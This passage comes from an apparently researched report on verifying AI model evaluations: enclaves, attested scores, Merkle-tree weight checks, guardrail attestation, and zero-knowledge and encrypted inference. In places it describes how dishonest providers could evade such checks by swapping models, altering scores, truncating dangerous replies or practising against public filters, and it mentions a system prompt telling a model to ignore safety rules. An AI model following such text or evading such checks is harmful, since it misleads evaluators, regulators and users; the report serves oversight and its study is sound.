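"Frontier-class" is also generous. Google had described Flash-Lite as the fastest and cheapest model in the Gemini 2.5 family, and it had been generally available for over a year by the time of the pilot. The real advance over GPT-2 was that the model was proprietary, its weights were secret, and Google's security staff had to approve their use. But a developer has much less to lose from the theft of a small, old model than from the theft of its best one. The pilot doesn't show that Google, or anyone else, would put a new flagship model through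 the same procedure.

A flagship model probably wouldn't fit on one GPU. Trask and colleagues name clusters of machines with encrypted connections as the next step. They also want to hide the model's architecture using deferred execution, a method the 2024 team had already been working on.

### Lawyers and code reviewers

Trask and colleagues conclude that the "procedural overhead and human coordination" that legal agreements and code review require have replaced computing overhead as the main obstacle to double-blind evaluation.

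Their evidence on computing overhead is thin. They put it at under 5% but didn't measure it in the pilot. The figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA post about the H100, and later measurements of newer GPUs ranged from about 1% to well over 30%, depending on the software. Still, the conclusion would hold even if the overhead were much higher. At 50%, a one-hour test would take an hour and a half, which wouldn't be a reason to cancel an evaluation.

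Most of the evidence on how much of people's time the process takes comes from the 2024 trial, which involved nearly 27 minutes of discussion and just over one minute of computing. For 2026, the paper gives no hours, legal costs or number of reviewers, although OpenMined thanks Google's security, legal and engineering staff for engaging with unfamiliar infrastructure. The conclusion therefore rests mainly on the judgement of people who went through the process twice. They are well placed to judge, but a breakdown of the time would have helped the next group to plan.

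Judging by the paper's account, engineering is another obstacle. The team left part of Gemini's code uninspected because rewriting it would have taken too much work, and no contract would have changed that. Large developers write their own fast versions of common operations, so others would probably also have to choose between rewriting such code and finding an evaluator who agrees not to inspect it.

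Some of the human work should take less effort in later evaluations. Two organisations can reuse a contract, and an evaluator that has already read PySyft's code needs to read only the changes. Developers change inference code often, though, and each change needs a new review.

The authors' long-term hope is again the lock icon, with automatic checks that need almost no human effort. Browsers can show that icon because a few recognised organisations issue certificates and browser makers decide which to trust. Double-blind evaluation has no equivalent yet. Someone would have to review the code on everyone's behalf, and both developers and evaluators would have to trust that review.

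New laws may give developers a reason to set up a standard procedure. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to commission independent audits from January 2028. MINT Research reports that Carly Tryens of AVERI sees a gap in such rules, which require security and privacy in audits but include little on how to achieve them. A developer that expects an audit every year has more reason to invest in a standard procedure than one taking part in a single pilot.

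### Hospitals and government testers

Medical researchers have been working on a similar problem for longer. A company that has built a model to find tumours in brain scans needs to test it on scans from many hospitals. The hospitals can't freely share the scans, and the company may not want to share the model. In 2023, MLCommons launched MedPerf, an open-source platform for such tests. It sends the model to each hospital and returns only the results, so the scans stay at the hospital.

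MedPerf has already worked at a far larger scale than double-blind evaluation of language models has. Dana-Farber, the Boston cancer institute, reports that researchers used it to compare 41 models of brain tumours across 32 sites on six continents. By August 2024, 51 institutions had joined a second study, according to MLCommons.

In its original form, MedPerf protects the patients' data much better than the model, which has to run on the hospital's computers. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, describes a newer version that puts both inside an enclave. MLCommons and Google announced it about three weeks before the Gemini pilot, and it runs on the same kind of machine, with Intel TDX, H100 GPUs and Confidential Space. The Gemini pilot's claim to a "world first" therefore applies only to commercial language models, because mutual secrecy between a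 model's owner and a data owner was already under way in medicine.

The medical version also divides roles better. Google hosts the machines but doesn't own the models, so it has no particular interest in how they score. The tests have also produced useful results. Mitchell gives the example of a model that was 95% accurate at one institution and 63% at another. A hospital relying on the first figure could have bought a tool that failed more than a third of the time on its own patients.

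The US government has begun to look at the same methods. In March 2026, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement between OpenMined and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which works on AI testing within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The two plan to use PySyft for evaluations in which the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential for commercial, legal or national security reasons. NIST expects the research to inform voluntary standards. It gives the example that such tests might measure how much AI raises workers' productivity. The sensitive material in that case would presumably be an employer's records as much as a developer's weights.

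ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes a simpler NIST service, opened in July, in which developers can volunteer models for testing on unseen data in a closed-off environment. The first three tasks ask models to analyse images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. Keeping the test data closed off guards against contamination, and a government laboratory is easier to trust as a host than a competitor. But a developer of a secret frontier model would still want to know who at the laboratory could copy the weights.

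## Attested benchmark scores and proof of which model is being served

In the Gemini pilot, AVERI could check the enclave because it took part in the test, but the public could not. Trask and colleagues also reported no score. Suppose a developer publicly reports that its model answered 720 of the 1,000 secret questions correctly. A customer who took no part in the test needs evidence that this score came from the stated test and model, and that the developer now serves the same model.

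### A score that the chip signs

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol that covers both points. It involves an evaluator, a developer, a regulator and the model's users. The evaluator and regulator agree on the questions and grading code before the test, and the developer sees neither.

The developer and the evaluator check an enclave's attestation, then send the enclave their encrypted files. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, which stops the two sides' code from interfering with the rest of the software, and releases a single overall score. It makes one hash of the model's weights and another of the questions and grading code together. The chip signs these hashes along with the measurement of the enclave's software, and the enclave publishes the signed record in a public log.

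Another enclave serves the model to users. It downloads the record, hashes the weights the developer sends, and shuts down if the hash doesn't match the record. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the model's hash, the user's prompt, the answer and the test score. Someone who got bomb-making instructions from a model with a high safety score could take this statement to the regulator as proof that the test had missed something.

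The design has a gap that would be easy to close. Schnabl and colleagues describe the score as part of the signed record, but their pseudocode signs only the hashes of the model and the test, and publishes the score separately. In a system built exactly that way, the host could change a score of 720 to 920 before it reached the log, and the signature would still be valid.

The public can learn little about the quality of a secret test from a correct signature. An evaluator could write 1,000 very easy questions, and their hash would look like any other. If the hashes match, readers know that two models were given the same test, but they depend on the regulator to judge whether it was a good one. Readers also can't see how many versions of the model the developer tried. The evaluator can, because it has to upload its questions for every run, and it could publish the number of runs next to the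 score.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues tried the protocol on the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, an open model. They ran it in Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which had no GPU, and compressed it to 4 bits per weight to fit in memory. The model answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (messages that may provoke offensive replies).

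| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 processor cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the GPU. At the prices Schnabl and colleagues give, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. They report that their audits cost 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but that figure is for an unprotected processor. Most of the enclave's extra cost came from running without a GPU. The enclave slowed the processor by only about 10%, though it required a larger machine at twice the price.

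The protocol lets a developer compress its model inside an enclave, which signs a statement that the compressed version came from the full one. The developer can then have the compressed version tested and serve the full one. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that others can accept the test result as an approximation of the full model's. Their accuracy figures are a reason for caution, although the GPU run also allowed longer prompts, which may explain part of the gap. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model crosses a danger threshold should test the version that people will use.

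Several other problems remain open. Everyone has to trust the company that makes the enclave, which in the prototype was Amazon, and Amazon also hosted it. The parties could repeat the test on several manufacturers' hardware and let readers choose which signature to believe, but every machine would hold the model's weights and the test questions, so a flaw in any one machine could leak both. Users might also be able to reconstruct parts of a model by sending it many prompts. The published protocol leaves out the details that would stop someone from replaying old messages.

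*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, January 2026), a successor, removed the worst of the slowdown. It used an Intel TDX enclave with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Its signed record contains hashes of the model, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the test questions and the score, which closes the gap in the pseudocode. The record also includes the GPU's own attestation. Running MMLU on the 8-billion-weight Llama took 7.93 minutes, compared with 7.73 in the same enclave without the hashing. If the test set is too large for protected memory, the enclave can hash each question as it reads it from disk, which raised the time from 7.80 to 8.78 minutes.

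*Cove*, a framework presented at the machine learning conference ICML, is meant to spare people from designing a new protocol for every combination of parties and secrets by providing reusable steps that they can join into longer audits. Its developers have published the code and run a confidential benchmark from start to finish on Intel enclaves, using the same dstack framework as Phala.

### Testing the service from outside

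Without such a system, it can be hard for customers to detect a substituted model by testing the service. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested models whose weights they had rounded to 8 bits, which makes a model cheaper to run. The programs they trained to tell the rounded models' text from the originals' were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Benchmarks hardly helped either. Llama 3 with 70 billion weights scored 78.2% on MMLU before rounding and 77.8% after, and the rounded version did slightly better on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. A dishonest provider could also recognize well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model.

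Newer methods work better. With *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, a customer sends 200 prompts and uses a private copy of the advertised model to calculate how surprising each answer would be coming from that model. Honest providers choose different sampling settings and add system prompts (standing instructions given to the model before the user's message), which shifts all the answers. The method therefore corrects for any shift across the whole batch and counts the answers that still stand out.

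The researchers simulated providers that secretly used another model for 10% of requests. The method caught them at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and it wrongly flagged honest providers at most 6.9% of the time. In one setting, where the substitute was the same model's previous release, the method never caught the switch, even with 400 requests.

Differences in precision can also leave traces in the output text. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) distinguished services that ran the same model at different declared precisions, perfectly in one case. But different companies ran the services, so precision may not have caused the difference.

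*API-TAIL* also requires a copy of the weights to compare the answers against, so customers can use it only for open models.

### How Modelwrap ties a service to its weights

Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells inference inside enclaves, built a tool called Modelwrap to give customers direct evidence of which model is being served. The chip's startup measurement doesn't cover the weights because they are loaded later. An enclave can hash the whole model before using it, as in the systems above, but repeating this for every proof is slow. Chantasantitam and colleagues took 43 seconds to produce a proof for a single prompt, including 27 seconds of hashing.

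Modelwrap splits the model's files into 4-kilobyte blocks and hashes each one. It then builds a Merkle tree by hashing groups of hashes together until only one hash, the root, is left.

A hash tree for a model with eight weights in four blocks, A to D, is small enough to work out by hand. The toy hash rule in this example multiplies the first number by 3 and the second by 7, adds the results and keeps the last two digits.

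| Item | Numbers | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 12, 5 | 36 + 35 = 71 | 71 |
| Block B | 8, 20 | 24 + 140 = 164 | 64 |
| Block C | 31, 4 | 93 + 28 = 121 | 21 |
| Block D | 9, 16 | 27 + 112 = 139 | 39 |
| A and B | 71, 64 | 213 + 448 = 661 | 61 |
| C and D | 21, 39 | 63 + 273 = 336 | 36 |
| Root | 61, 36 | 183 + 252 = 435 | 35 |

Anyone who knows the root, 35, can check block C without reading the other blocks. They need only the hash of D (39) and the combined hash of A and B (61). They hash C to get 21, combine 21 with 39 to get 36, and combine 61 with 36 to get 35, which matches the root. If the host had changed C's second weight from 4 to 5, these three results would be 28, 57 and 82, and the check would fail.

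The toy rule is easy to cheat because a block with weights 0 and 3 also hashes to 21. With a real hash function, nobody can feasibly find a second block with the same hash.

A 140-gigabyte model has about 34 million blocks. Each hash takes 32 bytes, so 128 of them fit into one 4-kilobyte block of the tree. The tree therefore needs only four layers above the data and adds about 0.8% to the storage.

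Tinfoil includes the root in the operating system's startup settings, which the chip measures, so the attestation report identifies the weights before the enclave loads any of them. Whenever the serving program reads a block, a part of Linux called dm-verity checks it against the root and returns an error if the block doesn't match. Checking every read stops a host from passing one inspection and then altering the disk. Android phones have protected their system files this way since 2013. In Tinfoil's tests on a fast drive, the checks made loading a model take about 80% longer, but they don't slow the model once its weights are in the GPU's memory.

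According to Tinfoil's *attestation architecture*, the company lists the hashes of the firmware, the virtual machine and the weights in a public file, and records each release's measurements in a log that it can add to but not edit. The customer's software automatically compares the running enclave with the published measurement, according to Tinfoil's *Understanding Verifiability*.

Anyone can check an open model by downloading the same version, running Modelwrap and seeing whether the root matches. If the model is secret, customers can see only that the root stays the same from day to day, so they know that the model hasn't changed but not how good or safe it is. If the enclave that ran the 1,000 questions had attested the score and signed the same root, customers would also know that the model answering them was the one that scored 720.

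The two systems' fingerprints can't yet be matched directly. *Attestable Audits* hashes the model itself, whereas Modelwrap's root hash covers a disk image that also contains configuration files, so the same weights have a different fingerprint in each system. An enclave could compute both fingerprints from one copy of the model and sign the pair. Chantasantitam and colleagues already do this for datasets that have two kinds of hash.

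### Changes that the hash misses

A model's behaviour also depends on the software and instructions around it, and most of these can change without affecting the root.

| Change | Does the root change? | What else the chip must measure |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stored at lower precision | Yes | Nothing |
| Weights rounded during loading | No | The serving program and its settings |
| Fine-tuned model saved as new weights | Yes | Nothing |
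| Fine-tuning kept in a separate adapter file | No | The adapter |
| New system prompt | No | The prompt |
| Added tools | No | The code that calls the tools |
| Filter in front of the model | No | The filter and its settings |

Rounding during loading is easy to overlook because the serving program converts the weights to a lower-precision format after the files on disk have passed every check. The effect varies a lot between models. In tests by Cai and colleagues, rounding reduced the 8-billion-weight Llama 3's score on the MATH benchmark from 20.4% to 15.2%, but made no difference to the 70-billion-weight version.

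Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller dataset, usually produces new weights and so a new root. The old score then no longer applies to the new model, which is correct. Chantasantitam and colleagues can also sign a proof that a new model was made by training an old one on particular data, which added about half a minute to a training run of four and a half hours. But the proof doesn't show how the new model behaves, so it would be better to repeat the test, which is quick compared with the training.

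An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how the original model behaves. A check on the original files alone would not detect it, so the measured software must either hash adapters too or refuse to load them.

The system prompt is harder to handle. Schnabl and colleagues ran ToxicChat with an instruction to be a helpful assistant, but a company could serve the same weights with an instruction to ignore all safety rules, and the root would be identical. The company could put its own system prompt in a measured file, but API customers often write their own. Strictly, a score applies only to the system prompts used in the test, so an evaluator should try several, including hostile ones.

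When a model uses tools, the chip can measure the code that calls a search engine but not the search engine itself. A model that couldn't explain how to make a poison during the test might find the instructions online a month later, even though every measurement still matched those taken during the test.

Attestation can also show that a provider is running the filter it claims to run. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an enclave measures an open-source filter and then loads a developer's secret AI agent behind it. The signature on each answer proves that the filter code ran. The researchers altered the filter's code, the attestation or the answer in 210 trials, and the check caught every change. Responses took 34% longer on average.

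However, one of Jin and colleagues' filters relied on Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, which they accessed through OpenRouter. The signature showed that the code had sent the text to OpenRouter, but not which model had judged it. The filter also caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and because its code is public, a dishonest developer could practise getting past it. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising such a proof as proof of safety.

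Measuring the whole configuration would catch most of these changes. Tinfoil's *Configuration reference* describes a measured file that declares the programs, models and routing inside an enclave. If the test and the public service used the same file, customers could compare the programs and routing as well as the weights. They would still need someone to read the software behind the measurements, which is often impossible. *OpenPcc* surveyed six designs for confidential inference, not including Tinfoil's, and found none that let an outsider rebuild a complete serving system and confirm its measurement.

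A strict match would also fail after every security patch, and developers might delay patches if each one meant repeating every test. The evaluator or regulator could instead publish a list of approved versions for each score, but would have to decide which changes are small enough for the old score to still apply.

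## Proving or computing a test result with cryptography alone

An attested score is only as reliable as the chip that signed it, and a host that can open the machine may be able to forge the signature. A zero-knowledge proof needs no special chip. If a developer proves that its model answered 720 of the 1,000 secret questions correctly, anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer without trusting the developer, the host or a manufacturer. Producing the proof takes extra computing time, and the developer still has to read the questions. Secure multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption can hide the questions as well as the model, but they are much slower.

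### From commitment to score

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, built the first complete system for proving test results on many kinds of model. A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and needs no exchange of messages, so the developer can publish it as a file. The method has four steps:

1. **Commit.** The developer's software translates the model into a circuit, a fixed list of arithmetic operations. The developer publishes a hash of the weights.
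2. **Test.** The developer runs the model on the questions in the normal way and saves each question with its answer.
3. **Prove.** For each pair, the developer computes a proof that the committed weights turn this question into this answer.
4. **Verify.** Anyone can check the proofs, confirm that they all contain the same hash, and count the correct answers.

Nearly all the cost is in step 3, which can wait until after the test. South and colleagues call this "predict, then prove".

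The developer can publish all the proofs with their answers, which lets readers calculate other statistics, such as whether a face recognition model does worse on some groups of people. But a rival could train a copy of the model on those answers. To avoid this, the developer can make one more proof, showing that the individual proofs are valid and that 720 answers match the key, and publish only the score. Someone then has to audit the scoring code. Scoring is simple for multiple-choice questions, but if a second language model grades the answers, the developer has to prove that model's computation too.

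In 2024, proving a test result with cryptography alone was practical only for small models. For a simple network that recognises handwritten digits, the proofs for the whole test set took up less than 100 megabytes. Small language models built to replicate GPT-2 needed a separate proof for each token they generated.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to training. The developer commits to its training data as well as its weights, and proves that training on this data produced these weights. An outsider can then send any test that can be written as a program, such as a search for copyrighted works in the data, and the developer returns the result with a proof.

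The cheapest audits cost $10 for a small recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. Proving one training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328.3 seconds, depending on the precision of the arithmetic, and checking that proof took about 10 milliseconds. A large language model has far more weights and goes through far more training steps, and the 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* still describes proofs of training as substantially harder than proofs of inference. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also warn that their method reveals the model's architecture and does not detect deliberately corrupted training data.

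In both designs the developer sees the test. An evaluator can limit the damage by requiring the developer to commit to its weights before receiving the 1,000 questions. The developer then can't train the tested model on the questions, but it can train its next model on them, so the evaluator would need new questions for each test.

### Why checking can be cheaper than computing

In the 1970s, the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check a matrix multiplication with much less computation than repeating it would take. Matrix multiplication makes up most of a language model's arithmetic.

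Suppose the developer multiplies two matrices, A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], and reports the product C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. The checker picks a random list of numbers r, for example (1, 2), and multiplies both sides by it:

- B times r is (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23), and A times that is (17 + 46, 51 + 92) = (63, 143).
- C times r is (19 + 44, 43 + 100) = (63, 143).

The results match. If the developer had reported 51 instead of 50 as the last entry of C, the second calculation would have given (63, 145), and the checker would have caught the error.

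The checker only multiplies matrices by lists, never by other matrices. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, multiplying two of them the usual way takes a trillion multiplications (10,000³). The check takes three matrix-by-list products, a total of 300 million multiplications (3 × 10,000²), about 3,300 times fewer.

The check can miss an error if r is unlucky. With r = (1, 0), both sides of the example give (19, 43) whether the last entry is 50 or 51. If the checker chooses each number in r at random from *s* possible values, a wrong product passes with a probability of at most 1/*s*. If the only values are 0 and 1, this bound is one half, but 20 independent repetitions bring it below one in a million. The developer must fix C before it learns r, or it could invent a wrong answer that passes.

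Freivalds' test alone keeps nothing secret, because the checker has to read A, B and C, and in a language model one of these matrices contains the weights.

### What a full proof adds

A full proof has to work for a checker who holds only a commitment to the weights, cover every layer of the model, and show that each layer's output became the next layer's input. For the linear layers, which multiply by a matrix, *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) recommends the sumcheck protocol. This lets a developer prove a claim about the sum of a very large set of numbers while the checker looks at only one value at the end.

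For example, suppose the developer claims that the four numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7 add up to 17. The formula f(x, y) = 3 − x + 2y + 3xy gives these numbers when x and y are each 0 or 1, and it also has values at other points.

1. The developer adds f(x, 0) and f(x, 1) and sends the result, 8 + x. The checker puts in 0 and 1, gets 8 and 9, and confirms that they add up to 17.
2. The checker picks a random x, for example 4, for which 8 + x is 12. The developer sends f(4, y), which is 14y − 1. Putting in 0 and 1 gives −1 and 13, which add up to 12.
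3. The checker picks a random y, for example 3, for which 14y − 1 is 41. The developer now has to show only that f(4, 3) is 41. It does this with a special kind of commitment that can prove one value of a formula without revealing the rest.

A developer that claimed a total of 18 would have to send a false formula in the first step. The true and false formulas are both straight lines, and two different lines meet at no more than one point. Unless the checker happens to pick that point, the developer has to send another false formula in the next step, and its last value will contradict the commitment. For a billion numbers, the protocol takes about 30 rounds.

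The developer can complete these rounds without contacting the checker by hashing all its messages so far and using the hash in place of the checker's random choice. It can't control the choice, because changing any message changes the hash. This produces a file that anyone can check later.

The final value, 41, still reveals something about the secret numbers, and enough such values would reveal all of them. A zero-knowledge proof therefore masks these values with random numbers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a fast system without this masking and estimates that a developer who used it would leak its secret weights after about 20,000 proofs. The system is therefore suitable only for openly published models.

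### Why non-linear layers cost more

Proof systems work with whole numbers and handle only addition and multiplication efficiently. A language model also needs functions that are hard to build from those two operations. *NanoZK* (2026) identifies softmax, activation functions and normalisation as hard to turn into a circuit.

Softmax converts a list of numbers into proportions that add up to 1 by taking the exponential of each number and dividing it by the total of the exponentials. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues give an example in which the exponentials are ½ and 1, so the proportions should be ⅓ and ⅔. To use whole numbers, the developer counts in thousandths, which gives 500 and 1,000, with a total of 1,500. But 500 divided by 1,500 rounds to 0, and 1,000 divided by 1,500 rounds to 1, so the proportions are lost. Multiplying 500 and 1,000 by another 1,000 before dividing gives 333 and 667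 thousandths, which is close enough.

Each division needs its own check. To prove that 500,000 divided by 1,500 is 333, the developer supplies the remainder, 500, and the checker confirms that 333 × 1,500 + 500 = 500,000. The proof must also show that the remainder is smaller than 1,500, because otherwise a dishonest developer could supply a quotient of 100 and a remainder of 350,000, which satisfy the same equation.

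Systems use lookup tables for that check and for the exponentials. The developer shows that each pair of input and output appears in a public table of correct pairs. One lookup takes little computation, but Solberg counts about 700 billion of them for a single text of 16,384 tokens passing through a model with 32 billion weights.

### Proving times from 2024 to 2026

zkLLM, published in 2024, was the first system to prove inference by large language models. According to Solberg, it took under 15 minutes to prove each inference for models of up to 13 billion weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to produce a proof for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 and 2.36 seconds to check it. The proof was 183 kilobytes.

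Work in 2025 sped up proofs for small models. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues redesigned the proofs for GPT-2-sized models, and Solberg puts the proving time for GPT-2 at about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that another system, DeepProve, took 104 seconds for the smallest GPT-2 and 526 seconds for a larger version, with text only 16 tokens long.

In November 2026 two systems made proofs of much larger models practical. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which the company's researchers built with others at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an openly published model with 400 billion weights. Maverick is a mixture of experts, so it uses only some of its weights (about 17 billion) for each token, and the prover's work depends mainly on that smaller number.

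Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve runs at about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU. Each proof covers up to 1,024 tokens, takes up 18.78 megabytes and hides the weights. Checking a proof takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

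Solberg's Sable, the other November system, handles longer texts. It proved the computation of the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 over 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, and over 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds. Its proofs are larger, at about 135 mebibytes for 4,096 tokens, and take 19 seconds to check on one processor core.

A third developer, the start-up Attestable, reports 53 to 77 tokens per second on another model but has not published its code. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, by noze, describes those figures as alpha results on a single H100, with a limit of 16,000 tokens.

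The estimates below use these speeds to show roughly how long it would take to prove 1,000 answers. They assume one GPU, one proof for each question together with its answer, and texts that fill the stated length. They exclude the time to check the proofs.

| System | Model | Length of each text | Proving time | Time for 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | One inference | 15 minutes each | 250 hours |
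| Sable | 32 billion weights | 16,384 tokens | 398 seconds each | 111 hours |
| Sable | 32 billion weights | 4,096 tokens | 253 seconds for four | 18 hours |
| FlashProve | 400 billion weights | 1,024 tokens | About 224 seconds for 24 | 2.6 hours |

FlashProve also needs about 39 minutes to commit to the model, but one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. Its speed depends heavily on batch size. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports 111 tokens per second for 24 requests at a time but 17 for a single request. At the slower rate, the 1,000 answers would take about 16 hours.

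The evaluator would receive nearly 19 gigabytes of FlashProve proofs. Checking them one after another, at 17 seconds each, would take 4.7 hours, longer than the developer took to make them. But a check that uses only one thread takes 21 seconds, so a 24-core machine running 24 checks at once might finish in about 15 minutes.

Proving a result still takes far more computation than running the model. FlashProve used 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving software needed to process the same text, and Sable took 41 to 50 times as long as its own version without proofs. That overhead is prohibitive for a company answering millions of requests, but at Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents per 4,096-token request, 1,000 test questions would cost only $64.

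The length limit is a more serious obstacle for an evaluator. FlashProve's window of 1,024 tokens has to hold both the question and the model's output, and current models may write many thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. FlashProve suits short factual questions, but not tests in which a model works for hours as an agent.

### The proved model is not quite the served model

Commercial services run models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers in ways that depend on the chip, the software and how many requests the server handles at once. FlashProve and Sable replace the model with a whole-number version that always gives the same result for the same input, and their proofs cover that version rather than the original.

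The two versions often choose different words. Solberg compared Sable's version of Qwen2.5 with the original on Wikipedia text and found that the most likely next token was the same at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version of Maverick did better, disagreeing with the 16-bit model at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of text. But if disagreements occurred independently at 6.8% of positions, a 100-token reply would match throughout less than once in 1,000 attempts. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that, in a test, none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference matched FlashProve's version at every position.

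Different wording does not necessarily change the score. Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU and within 1.7 on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K. On the 1,000-question test, a 1.7-point difference would move a score of 720 by about 17, which could matter if the score is close to a danger threshold.

The developer could avoid the problem by selling the whole-number version to customers, but it would have to accept any loss of quality and rebuild its serving software. No major developer has announced plans to sell such a version.

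FlashProve has further gaps that matter in a safety test. By default, it proves only the token that follows the text in the window. An optional setting covers every token in a reply, but by a looser standard than requiring the model's top choice each time. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, which most services use to vary their answers. Solberg also points out that it accepts a reply that has been cut short as valid. A developer could remove the dangerous end of an answer before the evaluator saw it. Sable's proofs cover the whole reply, including the rule for when to stop.

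*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent project despite its name, tries to prove the floating-point computation that the server actually ran. The server records its intermediate results, and the prover later checks a random sample, allowing for normal rounding errors. This works with unmodified serving software, but checking only a sample gives a weaker guarantee. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% requires 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

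Song has tested the complete proof mainly on small models. The proof for a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of GPU time. Song says that part of the argument that secrets stay hidden in this version is unfinished.

Sampling takes even less computation if the developer can reveal a little of the model. In the scheme from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the developer commits to its intermediate results in 5.8 milliseconds and then opens one random path through the network. The checker needs about 12 milliseconds. But the opened path includes some of the weights, so a developer with a secret model could not allow many of these checks.

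### Hiding the questions from the developer

Multi-party computation can hide the test questions from the developer, but the parties spend much of the running time communicating. Each party can add its shares of the secret numbers on its own, but multiplying two secret numbers requires the parties to exchange messages, and computing a softmax requires many such exchanges.

*From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of methods for checking AI services, credits the PUMA system with the first test on a 7-billion-weight model. PUMA took about 5 minutes per token. At that speed, 1,000 one-letter answers would take 83 hours, and 1,000 answers of 100 tokens would take almost a year. Most tests have used models no larger than BERT, a 2018 language model with at most a few hundred million weights. *FuseFSS* (2026), a newer two-server system, reports results for the larger version of BERT on texts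 of 128 tokens.

PUMA divides the work among three parties, so the developer and evaluator would need a third organisation. In the usual three-party design, any two parties could reconstruct everything by pooling their shares. PUMA and *FuseFSS* also assume "semi-honest" parties, who may try to learn secrets but follow the protocol. An evaluator may not want to assume this, because a developer that follows every rule would test the right model even without supervision. Stronger protocols can handle parties that cheat, but they need far more communication. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated that training a small image network with one might require sending 5 petabytes of data, at a cost of $450,000.

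Homomorphic encryption needs far fewer messages, but its encrypted numbers contain random noise that grows with each multiplication. The server eventually has to reduce this noise with a slow operation called bootstrapping.

*HE-Guardrail* (2026) traces this work from BERT-style models to reading prompts with Llama and GPT, and then to writing text one token at a time. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, built a system that writes a whole reply without contacting the client along the way. On one H100, the smallest GPT-2 took 4,630 seconds to read the prompt and then 544 seconds per token, down from 4,715 seconds per token before they optimised it. At those speeds, 1,000 one-token answers would take about 60 days, and 1,000 answers of 100 tokens each would take nearly two years. GPT-2 is also far too weak to be worth testing for dangerous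 abilities.

Researchers have begun to run larger models. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, ran an encrypted 128-token prompt through all 32 layers of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 on one H100 GPU. *Cachemir* (2026) covers text generation with models up to the same size, but estimates the total time from separate timings of the model's parts.

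Encrypted inference is closer to practical use when each test needs only one short result. In *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026), classifying a single encrypted DNA sequence took 1.86 hours on one GPU. A hospital with one important sample could wait that long, but 1,000 samples would take 11 weeks.

The methods differ in what each side learns and in whether the evaluator can be sure which model was tested. For the two private methods, the table covers the case where only the evaluator receives the answers.

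| Method | What the developer learns | What the evaluator learns | Does it identify the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | Questions and answers | The answers, or only the score | Yes, by its commitment |
| Multi-party computation | Little more than the number and length of the questions | The answers | Not without a further check |
| Homomorphic encryption | Little more than the number and length of the questions | The answers | Not without a further proof |

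With the two private methods, the evaluator may also test a different system from the one customers use. Researchers often replace softmax and similar functions with approximations that are easier to compute on hidden data. A safety filter can't read an encrypted question, so the developer would have to leave the filter out or run it under encryption too. *HE-Guardrail* addresses this problem.

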